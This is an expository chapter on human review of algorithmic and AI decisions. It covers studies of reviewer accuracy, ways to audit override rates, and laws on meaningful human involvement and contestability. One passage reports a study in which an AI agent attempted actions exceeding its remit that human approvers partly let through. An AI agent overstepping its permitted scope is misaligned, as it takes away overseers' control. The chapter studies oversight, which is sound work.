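Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in what amounted to an accidental test of human review. They take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software marked the case for "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

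For some time a glitch fed the software wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of facts from a family's record. Most scores were still about right, but some were too low and others too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool came into use.

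Staff caught many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported their choices. After investigators visited, the county offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

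Staff had more trouble correcting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls marked as mandatory by mistake and 34% of all calls marked as mandatory, so they were only somewhat more likely to reject a wrong flag than a right one. Not every rejected flag was an error, since staff also had to consider what the caller had said and how recently someone had investigated the family. The "right" score was also only a forecast.

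Reviewers elsewhere have also caught errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where human mistakes led to wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly light ones for violent offences. A single figure for *h* does not show which kind of error gets through, and that matters a great deal to the people affected.

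The Allegheny staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the facts were still correct. They also had time to look, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not test the factors separately, and they leave open whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Their results are compatible with those from the bail court. The glitch left the Allegheny reviewers with better data than the software had, whereas the bail judges saw the same facts as the software plus a few others of mixed value.

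### People and software together

Both of those studies come from a single place. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

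Combinations of people and software did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the software (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the software alone when the software was better (*g* = −0.54).

One study in the pool used the same set-up for several tasks, with software that was right 73% of the time in each. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. The software's 27% error rate puts the break-even ratio at about 2.7 for both tasks, so the difference in results came entirely from *h* and *f*. Vaccaro and colleagues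 suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

Which of the two averages matters depends on the alternative to having a person work with the software. If a law forbids insurers to refuse care without a human decision, the choice is between a nurse with software and a nurse without it, and the software helps. If the insurer could lawfully let the software decide alone, the choice is between a nurse with software and the software alone, and the nurse may be making things worse. Green similarly concluded from earlier studies that both lay people and officials tended to override in harmful ways.

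The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers paid by the task, so neither average predicts what a particular office would see. The software tested is also several years old. If software keeps improving while people stay the same, more tasks will become like the hotel-review task and fewer like the bird task.

### Reviewing language models

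More recent experiments have tested people who check language models, but few measure both *h* and *f*. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved or refused some of the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Under ordinary human-in-the-loop approval, they let through 40% of the actions that exceeded the agent's remit, which puts *h* at about 60%. Participants who had written their own permission rules for the agent let through 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already stopped the bad ones. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

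People can also gain from a model's advice without being fit to supervise it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Some wrote that they had deferred to the model as an expert. The gain doesn't show that they did better than the model would have alone, which an organisation needs to know before it lets people make the final decision.

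Reviewers can reject correct advice as well as defer to wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public, who made an identification and then saw an AI system's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In the formula's terms, their *f* was a bigger concern than their *h*. Training that only tells reviewers to be sceptical could therefore make things worse, because they would catch more errors but also spoil more correct results.

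Some organisations now have a second language model check the first, and this checker can also be judged by how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as overseers on 19 compliance tasks and collected 4,551 judgments. The models caught nearly all the errors when they could see the contrary evidence, but they also raised false alarms. When the evidence wasn't labelled by option, about 60% of the false alarms cited an inability to match evidence to options. Better-organised files might prevent many of these.

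Stricter rules for overriding have had mixed effects when the overseer is a model. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) compared models that had broad power to override with models that needed specified evidence to do so. On 96 planning tasks, the evidence rule raised the number of fully optimal answers by about six for one small model and lowered it by two for another. Requiring the overseer to copy out a key figure before deciding did not help consistently either.

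### What makes overrides better

The stronger bail judges and the Allegheny screeners both had information that the software lacked. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding that software predictions improved radiologists' accuracy only if the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. But reviewers don't always use what they know. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the software's, with the same weights whether or not they have extra information. A nurse who always takes the midpoint would turn the software's 14 days and her own estimate of 20 into 17. If she knows about the third-floor flat and is sure that the patient needs 21 days, she should choose 21, but averaging gives 17.5. When she has no extra information, averaging moves a good prediction towards her guess.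 She would do better to check whether she has information that the software lacks, and to accept its prediction if she doesn't.

Feedback could teach reviewers when to trust their own judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants in only 10 were told the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. Where participants saw explanations of the software's advice but got no feedback, they and the software together did worse than whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they got both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.3), although the margin of error included zero. No study had varied feedback deliberately, so the comparison is between different studies,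 and other differences between them may explain the gap.

An explanation can mislead a reviewer who cannot check it. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their choices got worse when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations.

In practice, reviewers mostly get feedback on one kind of mistake. Bail judges hear only about defendants they should not have released. A nurse who reviews claims for an insurer may hear from patients she wrongly refused, if they appeal, but will hardly ever hear from those she approved for a few more days of care than they needed. Reviewers who learn only from the errors they hear about will probably make fewer of those errors and more of the other kind. An organisation can partly correct this by following up a sample of cases regardless of their outcome.

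Reviewers also need time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. According to the EDPS, moderators who work for social media companies' subcontractors may have only seconds to judge an item that software has flagged. *LAAF* (2026), a review of ways to hold language-model systems accountable, reports repeated warnings that reviewers assigned to check every output come to approve outputs without really checking them when there is too much to read or the output is fluent enough. It adds that most independent tests of oversight have taken place under simulated conditions.

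An organisation can give reviewers more time for each file by sending them fewer files. In the insurance example, suppose the software can flag 200 of the 1,000 files as doubtful, and these contain 60 of its 80 errors. If the same nurses review only those 200, with the same *h* and *f*, they fix 24 errors and spoil 7 of the 140 correct results. That leaves 63 errors, including the 20 in files that nobody reviewed, compared with 80 without review and 94 when the nurses reviewed everything. They might do better still, since they have five times as long for each file.

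Sending reviewers the files that the software rates as uncertain works only if low confidence is a sign of error. The software had no field for stairs, so its confidence rating would have been just as high for the patient on the third floor. A glitch like the one in Allegheny County can also produce a wrong score without lowering the confidence rating. Reviewers therefore still need a random sample of the files that the software rates as easy.

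Limiting the number of overrides is another way to make reviewers selective. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company whose software decides how to stock more than 59,000 vending machines. They randomly gave workers no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two stock reductions per machine. Unlimited overrides reduced stock by 1.95% but also sales by 1.19%, so workers were removing some products that customers wanted. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers made better choices about which products to override. Experienced workers gained the most.

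The random assignment makes this strong evidence that people can tell their better overrides from their worse ones. But a quota is still unsuitable for decisions about people rather than products. If a nurse could change only two files a day, a third patient who needed more time would be refused because of the other patients reviewed that day. An insurer might get some of the same selectivity by asking for a second opinion once a nurse passes a certain number of overrides.

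Second opinions are useful in themselves because individual reviewers are inconsistent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained moderators' decisions with experts' verdicts on posts in two policy areas. A majority vote of three moderators scored 3.4 points higher than a single moderator in one area and 2.7 points higher in the other, on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms.

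None of these measures will help much if reviewers' goals differ from the purpose of the review. The EDPS reports experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from a system that was not, and others saw none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so more time would presumably have helped them serve those interests better.

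### Reading an override rate

Organisations often report how many results their reviewers change, because the number is easy to collect. In the running example, the nurses changed 78 files in 1,000, an override rate of 7.8%. The table compares the nurses with three other invented teams that face the same 80 errors.

| Reviewers | Files changed | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Errors left |
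|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick files at random | 78 | 6 | 72 | 146 |
| The nurses above | 78 | 32 | 46 | 94 |
| Have good information the software lacks | 78 | 70 | 8 | 18 |
| Change only the most glaring errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

The first three teams have the same override rate, but one leaves eight times as many errors as another. The last team has a very low override rate and does better than the nurses. A manager who saw only the override rates might mistake that team's work for nominal review, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or power to change anything.

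In some real settings, high override rates have accompanied poor results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The most compliant judges released over three times as many defendants as the least compliant, but the defendants assigned to the most compliant judges were no more likely to reoffend. The stricter judges' overrides seem to have kept people in jail without reducing reoffending.

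Fewer overrides are not always better. In Allegheny County, staff would have missed more children at risk if they had followed the faulty scores more closely. In the city Angelova studied, override rates did not distinguish the best judges from the worst. A low rate can reflect either good or poor review. If software errs in 2% of cases and reviewers fix every error and change nothing else, they override 2% of results. Reviewers who change 2% of results at random have the same rate, even if the software errs in 20% of cases.

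To estimate *h* and *f*, an organisation has to establish the right answer for some files, including some that reviewers left unchanged. It could draw a random sample and have experienced staff decide each case without seeing the software's result or the reviewer's. In the running example, the nurses confirmed 922 files, of which 48 were wrong, so a sample of 200 confirmed files would contain about ten missed errors. If the software erred in 2% of cases, the same sample would contain two or three, too few to judge the nurses' performance with much confidence. Random audits therefore reveal less about missed errors as the software improves.

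Human review achieves more for the same effort when it samples more heavily where errors are likely. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, analyzes a related problem, in which a language model rates every item and people rate only some. A study needs fewer human ratings if it concentrates them on the kinds of item where the model's ratings are least predictable.

The organisation can also plant files whose right answer it knows. If it slips 50 wrong results into the nurses' work and they catch 20, *h* is around 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known-wrong cases to train reviewers and making sure that overriding the system doesn't harm their careers. But testing only during training would miss a slow decline in reviewers' ability to catch errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability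 Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at spotting even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test staff after repeated exposure.

Errors planted to test reviewers are useful only if they resemble real ones. A patient's age entered as 740 would test whether the nurse is paying attention, while a missing note about stairs would test whether she reads the doctor's letter. The organisation also needs to plant correct results that look odd, such as a short stay for a very old patient who has recovered unusually fast, because a reviewer who overrides everything would get full marks on a test containing only errors.

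## When the law treats a human as having decided

Many legal duties apply only if software makes a decision "solely", or without human involvement, so a deployer may escape them by adding a reviewer, even one who never changes a result. *Humans in the lead* (2026), which the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review in UK law. Such review helps to determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and data protection law can also require it in its own right.

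The rules differ in how much a person has to do to count as having decided, and an invented case helps to compare them. Every month, a large retailer's software analyses its employees' attendance and output and recommends no action, a warning or dismissal for each employee. A personnel officer confirms or changes the recommendations. She has had proper training, can open any employee's file and has the power to change any recommendation. She approves 60 recommendations an hour and has never changed one.

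How much her record of changing nothing counts against her depends on how many files it covers. If the software errs in 2% of cases, an hour's batch of 60 files has about a 30% chance of containing no errors, in which case a careful reviewer would change nothing. Over 600 files, even a reviewer who caught only 40% of the errors would have less than a 1% chance of changing nothing. If she has changed nothing after ten hours, either the software's error rate is well below 2% or she is catching very few errors. Only an audit of the files she approved could show which.

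### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has such effects, so the retailer's position depends on whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

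Article 22 permits solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The retailer would struggle to qualify for any of the exceptions. It would find it hard to call full automation necessary when managers can dismiss people without it, and few employees feel free to refuse consent to their employer.

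The EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone invokes it, although the article's wording suggests a right that somebody has to claim. So if the officer's approval doesn't count as a human decision, the retailer is breaking the law even if no employee complains.

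The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. In its view, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must have some actual influence on the result.

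The personnel officer has the authority and the competence, but she probably lacks influence, since every result would have been the same without her. The retailer could answer that she would have stepped in if the software had been wrong, but it would need evidence, such as planted errors that she caught, and few deployers collect any. Courts have before now examined what people with a formal role actually contributed. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

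An employee may lack the evidence to make this argument. The GDPR obliges deployers to explain the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22. If the retailer says the officer decided, it will also say it owes no such explanation, and the employee may never learn that the officer approves a file a minute. A regulator can demand the retailer's records, but an employee who doesn't know how the retailer decides has little reason to complain.

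In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list the situations in which a deployer may fully automate a decision. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision, which would weaken the argument against the retailer on that exception. The proposal would not clarify what "solely" means. The package's amendments to the AI Act, which became law in July 2026, are separate and did not change Article 22.

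### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant known in court as OQ could not get a loan and asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA gave only general information about its method. It argued that the lender made the decision and that SCHUFA only supplied a number.

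The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court relied partly on the German court's statement that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as reported by Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency. The lender could not supply one either because, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, it generally does not know how the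 agency calculates scores.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German law provided a valid exception, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

SCHUFA produced a prediction without a recommendation. Under the judgment, a prediction can count as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always act on it. If an outside company supplied the forecast of 14 days in rehabilitation, and the insurer almost never paid for more, that company might, in law, have made the decision before the nurse opened the file.

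The personnel officer has followed the software in every case, not just "almost all", but the SCHUFA judgment may still not apply to her employer. That case involved two companies, each of which held part of the explanation. If the retailer runs the software itself, or pays a vendor to run it on the retailer's instructions, the retailer is responsible for the whole process and the gap that worried the Court is much smaller. The employees would do better to argue directly that her approval involves too little judgment to count as a human decision.

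The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". If regulators looked only at how often a bank's decisions matched the scores, the bank could protect itself by having its staff depart from one score in ten at random. This would make the bank seem more independent but make its decisions worse.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

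The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test. A deployer may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change is not retroactive.

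Stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on special-category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. A deployer may fully automate these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if a contract or a law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest in it.

If the officer's involvement is not meaningful, the consequences for the retailer depend largely on whether the software counts sick leave as absence. If it uses only late arrivals and sales figures, the retailer owes its employees the safeguards but may go on dismissing them as before. If it also counts days of sick leave, it is probably using health data, which would make most of the dismissals unlawful. The case for calling the officer's involvement meaningful is weak, because the result is based entirely on the software's profile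 of each employee.

The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where special-category data was involved. One argument for the change is that the old rule gave a deployer that wanted to automate a reason to keep someone like the personnel officer as cover, whereas it can now drop her and spend the money on people who answer challenges. But nothing obliges it to do so, and a deployer that keeps her can still claim that it owes no safeguards under Article 22C. LOTI notes that wider data protection law, and rules specific to the public sector, can still require human review and transparency for decisions outside Article 22.

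Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying classes of case that do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require a minimum time per file, or to declare that a trained officer's approval is always enough. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Guidance cannot change the statutory test.

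The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The personnel officer would pass easily, because she has that opportunity every minute and doesn't have to use it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority is enough for the intelligence services, whereas other deployers need something closer to real authority. The police fall in between, because they can withhold the usual safeguards for listed reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

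### California's three tests of human involvement

Regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) specify what a human reviewer must do. They came into force on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The agency removed references to artificial intelligence from the definition. When a commenter feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI, the agency replied that the rules apply whatever the technology.

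Taft's *Reminder* (2026) quotes the three things that human involvement requires. The officer clearly does two of them.

| What the reviewer must do | The personnel officer |
|---|---|
| Know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision | Yes, from her training |
| Review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision | Doubtful at one minute a file |
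| Have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis | Yes |

The requirement to review and analyse concerns how she examines each file. It sets no minimum time and does not oblige her to disagree with the recommendations. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each file would satisfy it even if she changed none, and one who only glanced at each file would not, even if she changed every tenth. The best evidence would therefore be the retailer's computer logs. The retailer has a reasonable case if they show that she opens the attendance record and the personnel file before approving a dismissal, but not if they show that she sees only the score and a button. She might also spend longer on some files than others. If she approves 55 recommendations of "no action" in ten minutes, she has 50 minutes left for the other five, so she could average 60 files an hour and still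 review every dismissal properly.

If she meets all three requirements, the retailer's software falls outside the rules on automated decisions. Otherwise, the retailer has new duties whenever it makes a "significant decision", which covers financial services, housing, education, employment, independent contracting work and healthcare. It must notify people before it uses the software. On request, it must explain in plain language the software's purpose and logic and how it used the output. It must also let people opt out and have another way to make decisions about those who do.

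A business need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, according to a summary in the National Law Review. There are other exceptions, including one for some hiring decisions. So the retailer could leave the officer's routine as it is, accept that she doesn't count, and employ someone else to hear appeals. A person would then properly review only the files of employees who appealed. That may be a good use of reviewers' time if the employees with wrong results are the ones who appeal, but an opt-out would have let employees avoid the software from the start.

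### SB 947 and the duty to corroborate

California has a separate law for the workplace, Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, deals with discipline and dismissal by public and private employers. It covers any system that uses machine learning, statistics or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment.

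An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. When it makes the decision, it must also send the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used, but the law gives no right of appeal.

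SB 947 regulates some decisions that the privacy regulations don't cover because a human took part in them. A retailer that falls under California's privacy act has to comply with both.

Neither "solely" nor "primarily" has a definition in the Act. The burden of proof may make up for some of that. Once somebody shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the duties on human review and notice. The retailer would find it hard to show that software with which its officer has never disagreed was only a minor influence. (The clause on the burden of proof refers at one point to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a remnant of an earlier draft, and an employer might try to argue that it doesn't cover dismissals.)

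The retailer's better defence is that the officer corroborates the output. The wording allows her to do this using "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). If the software recommends dismissing a man for arriving late 12 times, she can open the clock-in records, count 12 late arrivals and approve, which might take a minute. This check would catch an error in the software's arithmetic but not a broken card reader at the staff entrance, because the records would contain the same false times.

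The amendments shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) indicate that an earlier version would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. An investigator might have asked the man's supervisor and learned about the card reader. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they had a source of correct facts outside the software. The enacted law allows a reviewer to consult such sources, including personnel files and witnesses, but does not require it.

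Mere approval should still fall short, because an officer who clicks "confirm" without comparing the output with anything has not corroborated it, whatever her training. The retailer would then have relied on the software alone, or at least primarily and without the required check, and each notice saying that a human had corroborated the output would be false. The outcome depends on what she does in her minute, much as it does under the privacy regulations, though SB 947 accepts a narrower check.

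#### Gig workers

An article in the National Law Review mentions a "specific carveout for gig workers", people who take individual jobs through an app. The Act doesn't exclude them by name, but its final version protects an "employee" where earlier versions protected a "worker", a term that included independent contractors. The amendments also removed most references to "deactivation", the usual way a platform dismisses a driver or courier.

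The boundary is therefore less firm than an express exclusion would be. The Act defines "employ" as "engage, suffer, or permit to work", so a courier wrongly classified as a contractor could argue that he is an employee. A genuine contractor cannot use SB 947 but may have rights under the privacy regulations, which count decisions about independent contracting opportunities as significant. If a platform cuts him off and the person who approved the decision was as passive as the personnel officer, he may be entitled to notice and an explanation. An employee in the same city also benefits from the ban on sole reliance.

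An employer and a union can waive the Act through a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The Act also exempts some work done under federal law or contracts in aviation, defence and space.

#### Enforcement

California's Labor Commissioner may investigate violations, order temporary relief and issue citations, and public prosecutors can sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employee wrongly dismissed by software cannot sue under the Act for lost wages or emotional distress. The article that mentions the gig-worker carve-out calls this a serious weakness.

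Employees may be able to sue indirectly under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. The same article treats such suits as available, while another National Law Review article says only that employers "may face attempts" to bring them. SB 947 does not mention the Act, so courts will probably have to decide whether the suits are allowed.

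The retailer's financial incentive to review files properly depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, as some invented figures show. Suppose an officer costs the retailer $50 an hour. A one-minute review costs about $0.83 and a 15-minute review costs $12.50, so proper review adds $11.67 per disciplinary file. If the only penalty is $500, the retailer saves money by skipping proper review when the chance of a penalty is below about 2.3% per file. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and one careless file may involve several violations, so the true threshold is lower. A dismissed employee's claim for a year's wages would have lowered it much further.

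### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight is a duty in itself. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

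- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

Although adding a reviewer can take a decision out of Article 22, it does not generally take a system out of Article 14. A system on the high-risk list may avoid high-risk status, and therefore Article 14, if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and the retailer's software profiles every employee it scores.

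The personnel officer largely meets the requirements of Article 14. She has the training and the power to override, and the article doesn't limit how many files she may approve in an hour. It mainly regulates how systems are designed. A vendor could meet most of its obligations by giving her clear scores, a warning about automation bias and a large "override" button, before the retailer had decided how many files to send her.

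The pace is the retailer's responsibility. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An employee could reasonably argue that support includes enough time to read a file, but the Act does not mention time per case.

The EU AI Act's general rule requires only that a person be able to check a high-risk system's output. The Act has a more concrete rule for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Deployers generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Two hurried reviewers may still accept the same wrong match, but the rule at least requires them to check it.

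These duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, an employee in the EU who wants to challenge the officer's 60 approvals an hour will have to rely mainly on Article 22 and show that no human really made the decisions.

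## What it takes to contest a decision

Suppose a retailer's software counts 12 late arrivals by an employee and recommends dismissing him. A personnel officer checks the count against the clock-in records and approves the dismissal, but the records are false because the card reader at the staff entrance was broken. If nobody notices, the dismissal stands unless the employee can contest it. Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a decision and get it changed, so an appeal form that never changes the result doesn't make a decision more contestable.

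### From notice to correction

A successful challenge depends on a series of steps, most of which the retailer controls.

| Step | What it means for the dismissed man | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | He learns that software recommended the dismissal | The letter mentions only "a review of attendance" |
| Reasons | He learns that the ground was 12 late arrivals | The letter says that his score was too low |
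| Access to the data | He sees the date and time of each arrival | The retailer has only a total from its vendor |
| A chance to answer | He sends till records that show him serving customers at those times | The form accepts no attachments |
| A reviewer able to change the result | Someone reads the till records and can reinstate him | The reviewer may only recheck the arithmetic |
| A deadline | The answer comes while he can still go back | Someone else has his job by then |
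| A remedy | He gets back his job and lost pay | He gets an apology |
| Correction for others | The retailer mends the card reader and reopens other cases from that entrance | It corrects only his record |

One missing step can make the others useless. Without the dates, the man cannot tell which till records to ask for, so even a conscientious reviewer with full authority sees the same 12 late arrivals the personnel officer saw and confirms the dismissal.

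If each of the seven steps from notice to remedy works 90% of the time, independently of the others, an employee with a good case has about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of winning a full remedy. If access to the data works only 30% of the time, that chance falls to 16%. Raising access back to 90% would then help more than making the other six steps perfect, which would increase the chance only to 30%. In practice, failures tend to cluster at the same careless employers, so more people probably win a full remedy than this calculation suggests.

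A reviewer who investigates can make up for some earlier failures, for instance by fetching the till records himself. But he can't help an employee who never learned there was a decision to appeal, and his investigation achieves nothing if he has no power to change the decision.

Unlike the other steps, correcting the rule for others is not necessary for the man to win. If the card reader produced false records for 40 people and five of them appeal successfully, the retailer can reinstate those five and leave the other 35 records uncorrected. The five have little reason to pursue the other 35 cases once they are back at work.

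### Rules, standards and design

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), a law review article, that individuals should have a right to contest automated decisions in addition to rules that govern whole systems. They distinguish such rights in two ways. The law can spell out the process in a detailed rule or leave it to a broad standard. It can also stop at procedure or add a substantive right, which settles what result the person is entitled to. That makes four types, which might look like this for the retailer:

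| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | A trained reviewer must read the file and answer within 45 days | The same, and the retailer must reinstate anyone whose recorded lateness was false |
| Broad standard | The retailer must offer a fair review | The same, and it may dismiss people only for good reason |

A regulator can easily enforce a detailed rule such as a deadline for answering appeals, but a retailer can comply by having a reviewer answer every appeal just before the deadline and change nothing. Under a broader standard, such as a requirement that review be "fair", a court would reject that kind of review, but the retailer decides what "fair" means until a case reaches court. The GDPR's right to "contest the decision" is a broad standard of this kind and specifies little procedure.

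The substantive right matters to the dismissed man because, under a purely procedural right, the reviewer could accept that he was never late and still uphold the dismissal. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss someone without good cause.

Any of these rights will be hard to use if the software doesn't keep the necessary records. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), treat contestability as something to build into a system from the start. The features they collect from earlier research include explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. For the retailer, one useful feature would be a log of which card reader recorded each arrival. After one successful appeal, the retailer could search the log to find the other 39 people, who would otherwise each have to discover the fault separately.

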